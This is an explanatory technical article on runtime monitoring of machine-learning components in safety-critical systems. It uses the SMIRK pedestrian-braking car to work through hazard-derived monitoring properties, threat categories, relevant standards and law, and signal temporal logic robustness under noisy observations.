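# Runtime verification of machine learning components: choosing what to monitor and which data to use

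## What runtime verification of a learned component involves

Runtime verification checks, while a system runs, whether its behaviour satisfies a stated property. A separate mechanism, the runtime monitor, observes the system and raises an alarm when its behaviour violates the property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes runtime verification as a lightweight formal method. Model checking and theorem proving try to cover every possible execution of a system, whereas a monitor examines only the current one and so gives no assurance about situations that have not yet arisen.

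Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. Learned components are harder to monitor than ordinary software, and a car that brakes for pedestrians illustrates most of the reasons.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety argument for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK must start emergency braking if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and only then. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the engineers call ghost braking. They judged that both failures could kill. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract a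 sudden emergency stop. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on the same system, names rear-end collisions as the likely result of ghost braking.

SMIRK's designers kept its operating conditions narrow: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Engineers call such a list the operational design domain (ODD).

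1. The radar detects an object, and ordinary code computes the time to collision on the assumption that car and object keep their present speed and direction.
2. If that time is under 4 seconds, the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network that answers yes or no.
3. After a yes, the image goes to an anomaly detector, another neural network, which estimates whether the image resembles the training data.
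4. A rule engine then applies common sense to the finding, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the car brakes at full power.

At 70 km/h, 4 seconds correspond to about 78 metres of road, and at SMIRK's ten images per second to some 40 images.

The anomaly detector and the rule engine form the runtime monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. When it rejects an image, the car does not brake and the driver remains in charge. In the 2021 description, a rejected image instead led to a request that the driver take over. The behaviour that follows an alarm is called the fallback, and the same alarm can trigger different fallbacks. The safety cage runs only after the pedestrian detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed.

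### Specify, build, instrument

Bartocci and colleagues divide runtime verification into three steps: specifying the property, generating a monitor from the specification, and connecting the monitor to the system, which they call instrumentation.

In runtime verification, a specification refers to a trace, the time-ordered record of observations from one run. In the car, these observations could be radar readings, images, the detector's answers and brake commands. The choice of observations limits which properties a monitor can check. For example, it cannot check a property about braking if the trace leaves out brake commands. Formally, a property is the set of traces that count as acceptable.

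The monitor reads the trace as it grows and returns a verdict: satisfied, violated or not yet decidable. Most monitors for learned components check a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. Consider the rule that the car never brakes at full power unless the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds away. A single brake command without such an object violates the rule, and no later event can repair the violation, so a finite trace is enough to prove it. Satisfaction is another matter. As long as the car keeps driving, the most that the monitor can report is that no violation has occurred so far. (Not every property allows even this much; the term for whether a monitor can usefully reach a verdict is monitorability.)

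Instrumentation determines which signals reach the monitor and whether the system waits for the verdict. SMIRK sends no brake command until the safety cage has finished its check. Waiting prevents a wrong action instead of only recording it, but the check uses up part of the 4 seconds.

The same steps carry over to other kinds of learning. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) uses them to check whether a program that learns by trial and reward has gathered enough experience. The monitor returns "unverified" until the program has tried every action in every state. A "violated" verdict can later change to "satisfied" as the program gains experience, whereas Bartocci and colleagues normally treat a verdict as final. A monitor's specification should state which meaning applies, because a fallback designed for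 final verdicts may be wrong for provisional ones.

### Why a conventional monitor is not enough

The rule about the radar object is easy to check because the car records every quantity in it. The same rule about a pedestrian is harder to check because the monitor must also determine whether the object is a pedestrian, and the car's only source of that information is the neural network being monitored.

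In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) use an emergency braking system to show why other sensors do not solve the problem. A laser measures distance but cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. Individual raw pixel values carry no usable information about a collision. They conclude that engineers must express the safety objective in terms of the model's inputs, internal values or outputs.

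This is hard to manage because nobody has written down what the model is supposed to do. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes learned components as "specified by their training data". The training data for SMIRK's detector contain three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. No rule states what makes them pedestrians, so there is no rule to turn into a monitor. The network's internal values do not help much either, because they do not correspond to concepts that a safety engineer could write a rule about.

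It is impossible to test every input in advance. SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels, and even if each pixel took only 256 levels of grey, the number of possible images would have roughly 870,000 digits. Mathematical proof could in principle cover whole regions of this space at once, but the National Academies report that researchers benchmark such methods on collections of small images and that the methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

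The monitor also cannot simply rely on the model's own confidence. Many classifiers give each answer a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Ferreira and colleagues explain that the usual calculation only rescales the outputs so that they add up to one, and that a network can give a wrong answer a high score.

Finally, the ground truth is missing at runtime. During development, engineers can count the detector's mistakes because the simulator supplies the exact position of every pedestrian. On the road, the correct answer is unavailable or arrives late. For example, the National Academies note that the true path of a car or pedestrian becomes available a few seconds after a system has predicted it. Engineers can use such delayed answers to correct the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, but they arrive too late to help a car that has 4 seconds left to brake.

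The monitor must therefore use a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can observe during operation. SMIRK's monitor cannot observe whether the detector is right, so it mainly checks whether the image looks familiar. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Such a network generally reconstructs images like those in its training set well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image.

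A proxy can be wrong in both directions. The detector may recognise a pedestrian correctly in an unfamiliar image, and it may mistake an ordinary shadow for a person in a familiar one. SMIRK's written requirements do not cover the second case, because they require the component to reject only false positives that do not resemble the training data. The autoencoder is also a learned component. Ferreira and colleagues caution that two networks trained on the same data need not learn the same features, so the images that are difficult for the autoencoder may not be those that are difficult for the detector. The autoencoder therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, because it lacks the simplicity that makes conventional monitors trustworthy.

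### Places to observe

Proxy signals can come from five places, and each leaves something open.

| Place | Example in the braking car | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Speed, position, weather and light, from separate sensors | Errors made under permitted conditions |
| Inputs | Brightness, noise or reconstruction error of the camera image | Whether this particular model copes with the image |
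| Internal activations | Values in a hidden layer, compared with those recorded in training | Which layer to read, and what a deviation means |
| Outputs | Confidence score, size and position of the detected figure, a pedestrian who vanishes between two images | Wrong answers that are confident and plausible |
| State of the whole system | Radar track, speed, time to collision, brake command | Which component caused the problem |

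How much an error matters also depends on the state of the whole system. Failing to detect a person 90 metres ahead is harmless at walking pace but may be fatal at 70 km/h. Ferreira and colleagues regard such context as a promising but little-used way to improve monitors, since most existing methods check only whether the model is wrong, not whether the mistake is dangerous at that moment.

SMIRK uses data from only some of these places. The autoencoder reads the input, and the rule engine checks the detector's finding against the radar data. No step in the published sequence reads the detector's internal activations or confirms that the car is travelling below 70 km/h in clear daylight.

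### Three kinds of threat

The choice of place depends on what could go wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort the dangers by the kind of input that causes them. They call an input a threat if it could cause the model to fail, whether or not it does in a given case. Their scheme uses three sets of inputs: those that comply with the ODD, those from the same distribution as the training data, and those the model handles correctly (the "model scope").

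An ODD violation is an input from outside the specified operating conditions. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 80 km/h. A single camera image looks the same at 80 as at 60 (SMIRK's training images all come from a stationary car), so the image is familiar and the detector may well be right. But the car is outside the conditions that its safety argument covers. A monitor can detect this from the speedometer but not from the image.

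An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data. To keep the categories separate, Dario and colleagues count an input as an OOD threat only if it still complies with the ODD. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. If the ODD requires clear daylight and does not mention clothing, an image of a person in a thick coat on a bright January morning complies with it. The detector may miss the person, or it may generalise and detect them.

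The remaining threat is an error on a familiar input. For example, a person crosses in ordinary clothes and light, much as in the training images, and the detector misses them. Checking the operating conditions or comparing the image with the training data would give no reason for an alarm. Only the model's activations or outputs might show signs of the failure. Dario and colleagues also place adversarial attacks in this category, meaning inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to mislead the model.

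An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is any input on which a given model fails, whether or not the input is familiar. If engineers replace the detector, the set of OMS inputs changes but the ODD stays the same. No one can determine that set exactly, because doing so would require the ground truth for every possible input.

In their scheme, Dario and colleagues place the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent it, but they acknowledge that real training data can fall outside. Their terms also differ from common usage. Many published "OOD detectors" read the model's activations or outputs, where an anomaly may come from a strange input or from the model's error on a normal one. Dario and colleagues therefore count these methods as OMS monitors and would judge them by whether they catch wrong predictions. Ferreira and colleagues argue for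 the same test, but the two works share three authors, so the agreement is not independent. A monitor's label is a poor guide to what it detects, and a buyer or assessor can learn more from the data it reads and the errors used to test it.

### The order of work

Engineers can design a monitor more reliably if they first choose the property to check. That property should follow from the system's hazards, as SMIRK's two requirements follow from missed pedestrians and ghost braking. They then state the property in terms that a monitor can evaluate, with quantities and time limits. Only then can they choose the data, because they now know what the signal has to represent and can see where a proxy falls short. A team that starts from an available detector, such as an autoencoder, will get an alarm for unfamiliar images but must then work out which danger, if any, that alarm reduces.

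Developers choose the alarm threshold after the data, and the choice is as much about safety as statistics. In SMIRK, a stricter safety cage would prevent more ghost braking but also block more braking for real people. The last step is to test the monitor on inputs with known correct answers and measure how often the alarm coincides with an actual error. If the results are poor, the threshold may need to change, or the signal or the property may have been the wrong choice.

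## Deriving the properties to monitor from the system's hazards

Engineers can justify a monitor's rule only if they can trace it back to a harm that it prevents, so they usually start from the harm and work towards the rule. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the translation with a mobile robot in an industrial building. With the hazard and the resulting rule added, the derivation has four steps:

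1. Hazard: the robot drives into a person.
2. High-level objective: the robot must not collide with a human.
3. Requirement on measurable variables: the braking distance stays shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle that the laser detects.
4. Monitor rule: if the difference between the two distances shrinks to a set margin, brake.

The requirement no longer mentions humans because the laser cannot distinguish them from other obstacles. The robot therefore brakes for every obstacle, including pallets. On a factory floor, the extra braking wastes some time but does little other harm, and the monitor needs only one subtraction and a sensor that engineers already know how to validate.

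### The SMOF method

*SMOF* (2018), by Machin, Guiochet and colleagues at the Toulouse laboratory LAAS, turns these steps into a method with supporting software. The method starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML, in which engineers describe a task in UML, a standard notation for software design, and apply guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than" to each message in the diagrams. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (2016), by Masson, Machin and colleagues, shows part of the resulting analysis for a factory robot that works beside people. If the robot presents its gripper later than planned, the person may no longer be paying attention and the gripper may hit them. The analysts rated this deviation as serious.

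The factory robot is a moving platform with an arm. Its hazard analysis contained 100 lines with a severity above zero, from which the engineers extracted 13 safety invariants. An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, written in variables that the monitor can observe. In a simple example, the arm must be folded whenever the platform reaches a speed V0. If *a* means "the arm is folded" and *v* is the speed, the invariant is:

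*a* or (*v* < V0)

A monitor that waits for this condition to fail is too late. SMOF therefore adds a safety margin below V0, which divides the robot's possible states into three groups:

| | Well below V0 | Within the margin | V0 or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | Safe | Warning | Warning |
| Arm extended | Safe | Warning | Catastrophic |

A warning state is one from which the robot could reach the catastrophic state in a single step. The monitor has to act there, and in this example it can brake the platform or lock the arm. Locking works only while the arm is folded, so a sensible strategy is to brake if the arm is extended and lock it if it is folded.

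The software automatically searches for such strategies and tests each candidate for safety and permissiveness. A strategy is safe if the robot can never reach a catastrophic state, and permissive if the robot can still reach the other states it needs for its work. Keeping the brakes on permanently would be safe but not permissive. The search gives a strong guarantee about the rules, but only if the robot behaves as the engineers modelled it and the monitor's observations are correct.

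### A robot on a runway

In SMOF, analysts choose the hazards to monitor by hand before the search begins. The LAAS group also applied the method to a robot that the French company Sterela developed to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. The analysts considered 1,623 possible deviations, found 97 with a severity above zero and grouped these into ten hazards. They assigned four of the ten to the monitor: dangerous speed, entry into a prohibited zone, collision, and a runway that nobody can clear in time for an emergency landing. Operating rules covered five others, for example by requiring the control tower to confirm that the runway is closed to aircraft. The remaining hazard, debris falling off the robot, was left to mechanical design.

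The blocked runway shows how much a property can differ from the hazard it is derived from. The engineers decided that the operator would fetch the robot from the runway, because letting it drive itself off would have required them to guarantee the navigation, the battery and everything else it needs for the drive. To fetch the robot, the operator must know where it is, and the robot already transmits its position over a link that the engineers considered reliable. The resulting property is that the robot must not move while communication is down. The monitor needs only the speed and the time since the link failed, and neither appears in the original description of the hazard. The engineers derived this property using their knowledge of the airport and the robot, not an algorithm.

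The collision property required a change to the hardware. To measure a lamp, the robot has to pass a sensor arm over it, but the arm must never come close to a person. The two lasers near the ground could not distinguish lamps from people, so the engineers added another laser scanner at the height of the arm. If a lower laser detects an object and the upper one does not, the object is low enough for the arm to pass over it. The engineers also gave the monitor a new action, because a full stop near every lamp would have made the measurement impossible. The monitor now restricts turns towards a lamp and stops the robot for anything taller.

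*Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same general approach to cars. Its safety rules come from a hazard and risk analysis that accounts for the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings at the time of the hazard.

### Where the derivation breaks

The runway engineers could tell lamps from people by height, but the braking car has no similarly simple way to tell pedestrians from vehicles. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the car should react differently to each, stopping fully for a pedestrian but perhaps slowing only slightly for a moving vehicle. The third step of the derivation therefore needs a variable that means "this object is a pedestrian", and the only component that supplies it is the neural network that the monitor is meant to check.

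Engineers therefore have to restate the property over the model's inputs, activations or outputs. For the braking car, this could mean:

- The camera image stays within the range of brightness and noise in which the detector passed its tests.
- The activations in a chosen layer stay close to those recorded for correctly detected pedestrians.
- A detected pedestrian does not disappear from one image to the next while the radar still tracks an object in the same place.

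These properties have a weaker connection to the hazard than the factory robot's rule does. If that robot's laser and brakes work and the obstacle stands still, keeping the braking distance below the measured distance prevents the collision. But a well-lit image does not guarantee a correct detection. Only test data can establish how often the detector is correct on well-lit images, and that rate may change when engineers retrain it.

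*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) emphasises the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions on a component. If a monitor checks a condition that is sufficient for safety, the system is safe whenever there is no alarm, but some alarms will be needless. If it checks a necessary condition, every alarm indicates real danger, but the system may also be unsafe when there is no alarm. The factory rule is close to a sufficient condition. Most properties of learned components are neither sufficient nor necessary, so engineers have to measure both needless alarms and missed dangers.

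Before choosing among such properties, engineers need to know what the detector must do for the car to be safe. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses this step, which connects the safety of the whole vehicle to the performance of its perception. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives an example of the resulting requirement, in which the detector must find each pedestrian in the critical range within any sequence of N images, with a high enough detection rate and a small enough position error to avoid collisions.

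A monitor can check only some parts of this requirement. The car can measure whether an object is within the critical range, and it can count images. SMIRK, the braking system described earlier, receives about 40 images in 4 seconds. One missed detection among them may be harmless, but a long run of misses is not, so a property about sequences of images fits the hazard better than one about single images. A monitor cannot check the detection rate at the moment when a person steps onto the road, because the rate describes many encounters and calculating it requires the ground truth. Engineers can test the rate before release and estimate it again from collected data.

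### Ranking errors by their consequences

A detector can be wrong in too many ways to monitor a separate property for each. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established engineering method, narrows them down. Analysts list how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, then deal with the worst consequences first. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies a version of this method to building a model, from the first request for data onwards. That can reveal why a model might be poor, but choosing what to monitor requires a list of the errors the finished model could make.

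Rick Salay and colleagues introduced such an analysis for classifiers in 2019, called Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (CFMEA). Its failures are misclassifications, such as a pedestrian classified as a vehicle or a shadow classified as a pedestrian. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the method can assess how severe the vehicle's control actions would be after different classification errors. An error that does not change the control action can be dropped from the list. For example, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian does not need its own monitor if the car would brake equally hard for both.

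*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) ranks errors in road traffic on a scale from one plus sign to four. Mistaking a pedestrian for background receives four, a vehicle for background three, and a pedestrian for a vehicle two. All other errors, including seeing a pedestrian where there is only background, receive one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also ranks missing a pedestrian above detecting one that isn't there. It rates the miss as catastrophic and the false detection as only "major", because a false detection could lead to useless abrupt braking.

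SMIRK's engineers treated ghost braking as more serious than a missed pedestrian because they counted on a driver who could compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for a sudden stop. In a car without a driver, no one can compensate, and missing the pedestrian is clearly worse. The severity of an error depends on who or what else can still intervene, so a team that takes its ranking from the literature also adopts assumptions about the vehicle. If SMIRK's engineers had followed the published rankings, they would have directed most of their effort away from ghost braking, the failure their monitor is meant to prevent.

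Ranking may also narrow the list less than engineers hope. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) organises the objects and road types that an automated car has to distinguish, including those that matter to traffic law, and examines which confusions between legal categories are harmless. A confusion could be harmless if the car ends up in the more cautious category. Only four legal categories were candidates for this, and two remained after the analysis excluded motorways and built-up areas, where a mistake leads to a badly wrong speed limit. Most of the other confusions lead directly to a breach of the rules. Engineers can therefore drop very few errors from the list for a car that has to obey the whole traffic code, though they can drop many for a braking assistant with one job.

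### Errors that matter only at some speeds and distances

A ranking by class still treats every missed pedestrian alike. The white paper discusses a more precise definition of risk as the expected cost of harm. The harm function depends on the situation, the correct answer and the model's answer, while a table of confusions contains only the two answers.

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) show how to include the situation. They simulated a car with an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier to detect the obstacle. The moving car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. The property was that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero, meaning no collision.

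Searching through all possible images was out of the question, so they replaced the classifier with two imaginary ones. One is always right and the other always wrong. Simulating the car with each of them divides the combinations of speed and distance into three regions:

- The car collides even with the perfect classifier. Better perception cannot help here, so the car needs a rule about speed or distance.
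- The car avoids a collision even with the classifier that is always wrong. Perception errors are harmless here.
- The car is safe with the perfect classifier and collides with the other one. This is the region of uncertainty, where an error by the real classifier can cause a crash.

U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception, and U⁻ is the set that is safe even if perception always fails. The region of uncertainty consists of the conditions in U⁺ that are not in U⁻. Calculating it requires only a model of the car, its brakes and its controller, and no knowledge of the neural network.

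Dreossi and colleagues then looked for actual errors. They generated road pictures with different positions of the obstacle and different levels of brightness, and showed them to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. It tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They fed such errors back into the simulation, with these results:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Outcome after the error |
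|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No collision |

To check whether the classifier's error had caused a collision, the researchers kept the speed at 27 mph and the distance at 45 metres but moved the obstacle to the side of the road, where the classifier recognised it. The simulated car then avoided the obstacle, so the error had been the cause. In another case, a different network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. This error made no difference because the system no longer used the camera at that distance.

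The results also show that a single threshold on time to collision, such as SMIRK's 4 seconds, would not have separated the dangerous errors from the others. At constant speed, a car travelling at 24 mph covers 35 metres in about 3.3 seconds, and one travelling at 31 mph covers 56 metres in about 4.0 seconds. The error caused only the second car to crash, even though it had more time. Six simulated cases cannot show where the boundary between harmless and dangerous errors lies on a real road, but they are enough to rule out using one number to describe it in every case.

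The rest of the system also affects how many of a network's errors matter. In a second simulation, a network that detected cows on the road controlled the brakes directly from camera images. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but when Dreossi and colleagues ran the simulation with images it misclassified, most runs ended in a collision. The first system had a radar as a backup for the last 30 metres, but they mention no such backup for the second.

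Engineers could use the region of uncertainty to decide when a monitor should be strict. A doubtful image inside the region would justify an alarm, but the monitor could tolerate the same doubt elsewhere and avoid a needless intervention. Ferreira and colleagues note that nobody had explored this for monitoring when they wrote their survey. They add that knowing the region could also help developers collect better data for designing monitors there.

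The method finds failures but does not prove that none exist. In the first simulation the obstacle never moved, whereas a pedestrian may turn around or start to run, and each variable added to model such movement enlarges the space to search. The researchers also had to define by hand how a distance in the simulation corresponds to a picture. A monitor that applies looser checks outside the region needs speed and distance readings from sensors that do not share the camera's weaknesses.

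### Properties for the braking car

Applying the steps so far to the braking car identifies three errors worth monitoring. The properties below are illustrations and lack the numbers and time limits that a real specification needs.

| Error | Consequence | Property to monitor | Candidate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The car does not brake and may hit the person, unless the driver reacts | While the radar tracks an object on a collision course, the detector does not switch from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" without a change in the radar track | Radar track, detector answers over several images, internal activations |
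| False pedestrian | Full braking for no reason, with a possible rear-end collision | The car brakes at full power only if the image is familiar and the detected figure matches the radar object in distance and plausible size | Reconstruction error of the image, size and position of the figure, radar distance |
| Wrong position | Braking for someone beside the road, or none for someone in front of the car | The position calculated from the image and the position measured by radar differ by no more than a set amount | Coordinates of the detected figure, camera geometry, radar distance and angle |

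Each of these properties describes a conflict between two things that should agree, both of which the car can observe, and none refers to whether the detector is right.

The row for the missed pedestrian has the largest gap. If the detector misses a person in every image, its output never changes, so the property is not violated before the collision. A stricter property would require an alarm whenever the radar detects an object that the detector cannot identify. That would catch the consistent miss, but it would also make the car more likely to brake unnecessarily. Internal activations might show that the network responded to the person even though it did not output a detection, so they are worth listing even though their meaning is uncertain. The monitor would also have to run when the detector finds no pedestrian, which SMIRK's monitor does not do.

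Wrong positions are easy to overlook because they don't show in the output of a detector that answers only yes or no. Engineers notice this kind of error when they start from the hazard, because the car should brake differently for a person in its lane than for a person on the verge.

### Duties in standards and law

Properties to monitor can also come from standards and laws, which oblige manufacturers to observe or record certain things whether or not the hazard analysis has identified a need for them. Most of these duties concern collecting evidence during operation, and only a few effectively require a runtime monitor.

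For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous, because the function is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A detector that misses a person in a winter coat falls under ISO 21448 because nothing in it has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that components with the lowest ISO 26262 rating, "QM" for quality management, often escape rigorous safety evaluation because of a common misunderstanding of the rating. The rating covers only faults, so it is no reason to leave a learned component unmonitored. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements both standards with guidance specific to AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation.

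In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Of all the documents here, it comes closest to prescribing a runtime monitor, because it calls for checks on both inputs and outputs during use. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. In a doctoral thesis on monitoring autonomous aircraft and similar systems, Schirmer (2026) examines how aviation safety documents translate into monitoring and how to express the required behaviour formally.

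The EU AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity. Article 12 covers logs, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 72 covers the provider's monitoring after the sale. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU safety laws.

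| Source | What to monitor or record | What engineers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Experience from vehicles in use, to find hazards and triggering conditions that the analysis missed | Which signals to collect, and whether the car itself needs a monitor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Behaviour of the AI component in operation, to check that the safety argument still holds | The measures, their limits and the response to a deviation |
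| EASA guidance | Inputs against the operating limits, outputs against the performance limits, and data for explaining events afterwards | The limits, the detection method and the way to inform the user |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and support later monitoring | Which events are relevant, and how much detail to store |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No fixed list of signals; the system must remain accurate, robust and secure throughout its life | The metrics and their levels, and whether to add a backup or fail-safe plan |
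| AI Act, Article 72 | Data on the system's performance over its lifetime, which the provider must collect and analyse | The monitoring plan, including the data and the methods of analysis |

The braking car largely falls outside these articles. The AI Act leaves type-approved road vehicles to vehicle legislation and requires only that future rules under that legislation take account of the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 12 and 15. The car's manufacturer therefore has to look first to vehicle law and the ISO standards.

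None of these documents contains a property as specific as those in the table for the braking car, but they do affect what the system has to store. Suppose engineers choose to monitor whether the camera and the radar agree on a pedestrian's position to within a set distance. They cannot tell from a log of alarms alone whether that distance was too large. To check, they need the system to record both positions with their times, including those from encounters in which the monitor raised no alarm.

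## Stating a property so that it can be checked in time to respond

The properties listed for the braking car need numbers and time limits before a program can check them. Engineers usually specify these in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) suits physical machines because its formulas refer directly to measured quantities such as speed and distance.

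The basic element of an STL formula is a predicate, a comparison that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the speed is below 20 m/s". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates. The letter G means "always" and F means "eventually", and a time interval after either letter limits how far ahead it reaches. Here are three examples:

- **G (gap > stopping distance).** At every moment, the distance to the obstacle exceeds the distance the car needs to stop.
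- **G (distance < 0.9 ⇒ speed ≤ 0.6).** Whenever a robot arm carries a box within 0.9 metres of a human inspector, the box moves no faster than 0.6 m/s. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, set this requirement for a simulated arm.
- **G[10,∞) (error ≥ 1.25 ⇒ F[0,5] G[0,5] error ≤ 1.25).** From the tenth second onwards, whenever a car strays from the centre of its lane by 1.25 or more, it returns within 5 seconds and stays there for another 5. The formula comes from a driving experiment by Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*.

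### The margin by which a property holds

An STL formula is either true or false, and it also has a robustness value, the signed margin by which it holds. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the robustness rules for predicates, "not", "and" and "until". The rules for the other operators follow from these.

| Formula | Robustness |
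|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| G A | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| F A | The largest value of A in the interval |

A positive value means that the formula holds, and a negative value means that it does not. The size of the value is harder to interpret because a formula may combine different units. The rule for the robot arm amounts to "the box is not close, or it is slow". If the box is 1.1 metres away and moves at 0.5 m/s, the first part holds by 0.2 metres and the second by 0.1 m/s, so the robustness is the larger number, 0.2. Measuring the distance in centimetres would give 20 instead. The sign does not change, but engineers who want a larger value to mean less danger have to put the quantities on a common scale first.

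### The stopping distance as a property

The braking rule avoids this difficulty because both of its quantities are distances. If *v* is the speed, *t* the time from alarm to braking and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is:

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), starts braking 0.5 seconds after an alarm and slows down by 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while braking, 26.25 metres in total. The robustness at each moment is the measured gap minus this distance. If the car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed, four readings might look like this:

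| Measured gap | Margin | Margin if the true gap is 2 m shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 13.75 m | 11.75 m |
| 34 m | 7.75 m | 5.75 m |
| 27 m | 0.75 m | −1.25 m |
| 25 m | −1.25 m | −3.25 m |

A monitor that treats the readings as exact raises its alarm at 25 metres, which is too late for the car to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h. If the range sensor may be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to subtract 2 metres from each reading, which moves the alarm one reading earlier, to 27 metres.

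Even that can be too late, because if the reading of 27 metres is 2 metres too long, the true gap is already 25 metres. The monitor has to act on the last reading at which braking still works, so it must also allow for the distance the car covers before the next reading. In the table the readings are up to 7 metres apart, so the alarm would have to come at 34 metres. With ten readings per second, as in SMIRK, the car covers 1.5 metres between readings, and a threshold of 26.25 + 2 + 1.5 = 29.75 metres is enough. The safety margin in SMOF, the method for factory and airport robots described earlier, serves the same purpose.

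The threshold also has to change with speed. At 70 km/h the same car needs about 41 metres to stop, or 2.1 seconds of travel, compared with 1.75 seconds at 54 km/h. If the speed reading is 54 km/h (15 m/s) but the car is moving at 15.5 m/s, it needs another 1.5 metres to stop.

### What a noisy observation does to a verdict

A range error of up to 2 metres cannot change the verdict on the braking rule if the margin is above 2 metres or below −2 metres. Between those values the verdict is uncertain, and engineers have to decide beforehand how the car responds. Treating an uncertain verdict as a violation protects the person on the road but causes more needless braking. A milder response, such as light braking until the next reading, may be a reasonable compromise.

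Monitors that use robustness in this way are sound but incomplete, according to *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024). Their verdicts are always right, but they sometimes give none when one is possible. For example, the statement "the gap is above 26 metres or below 27 metres" is true of every number. For a reading of 26.5 metres, each half holds by 0.5 metres, so the robustness is 0.5. If the reading may be off by 2 metres, the monitor cannot confirm the statement because the possible error exceeds the robustness. Researchers have since developed complete monitors for errors within known limits. The same paper extends them to timestamps whose error combines an unknown constant delay with a smaller variation from one observation to the next. For the car, a radar reading that arrives 0.1 seconds late makes the obstacle appear 1.5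 metres too far away.

Observations can also go missing or arrive in the wrong order. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention out-of-order messages from the Mars Science Laboratory and lost telemetry from unmanned aircraft. They study four faults, in which a message is lost, swapped with its neighbour, corrupted or repeated, and ask which properties are immune to each. Suppose a car may brake only after the detector has found a pedestrian in three images in a row. If the camera link delivers one image three times, a single false detection would satisfy the rule. The rule is safer if the monitor also checks that the three images have different timestamps. An allowance for range error would not help, because every value in the trace could be accurate.

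### Properties that no finite trace can settle

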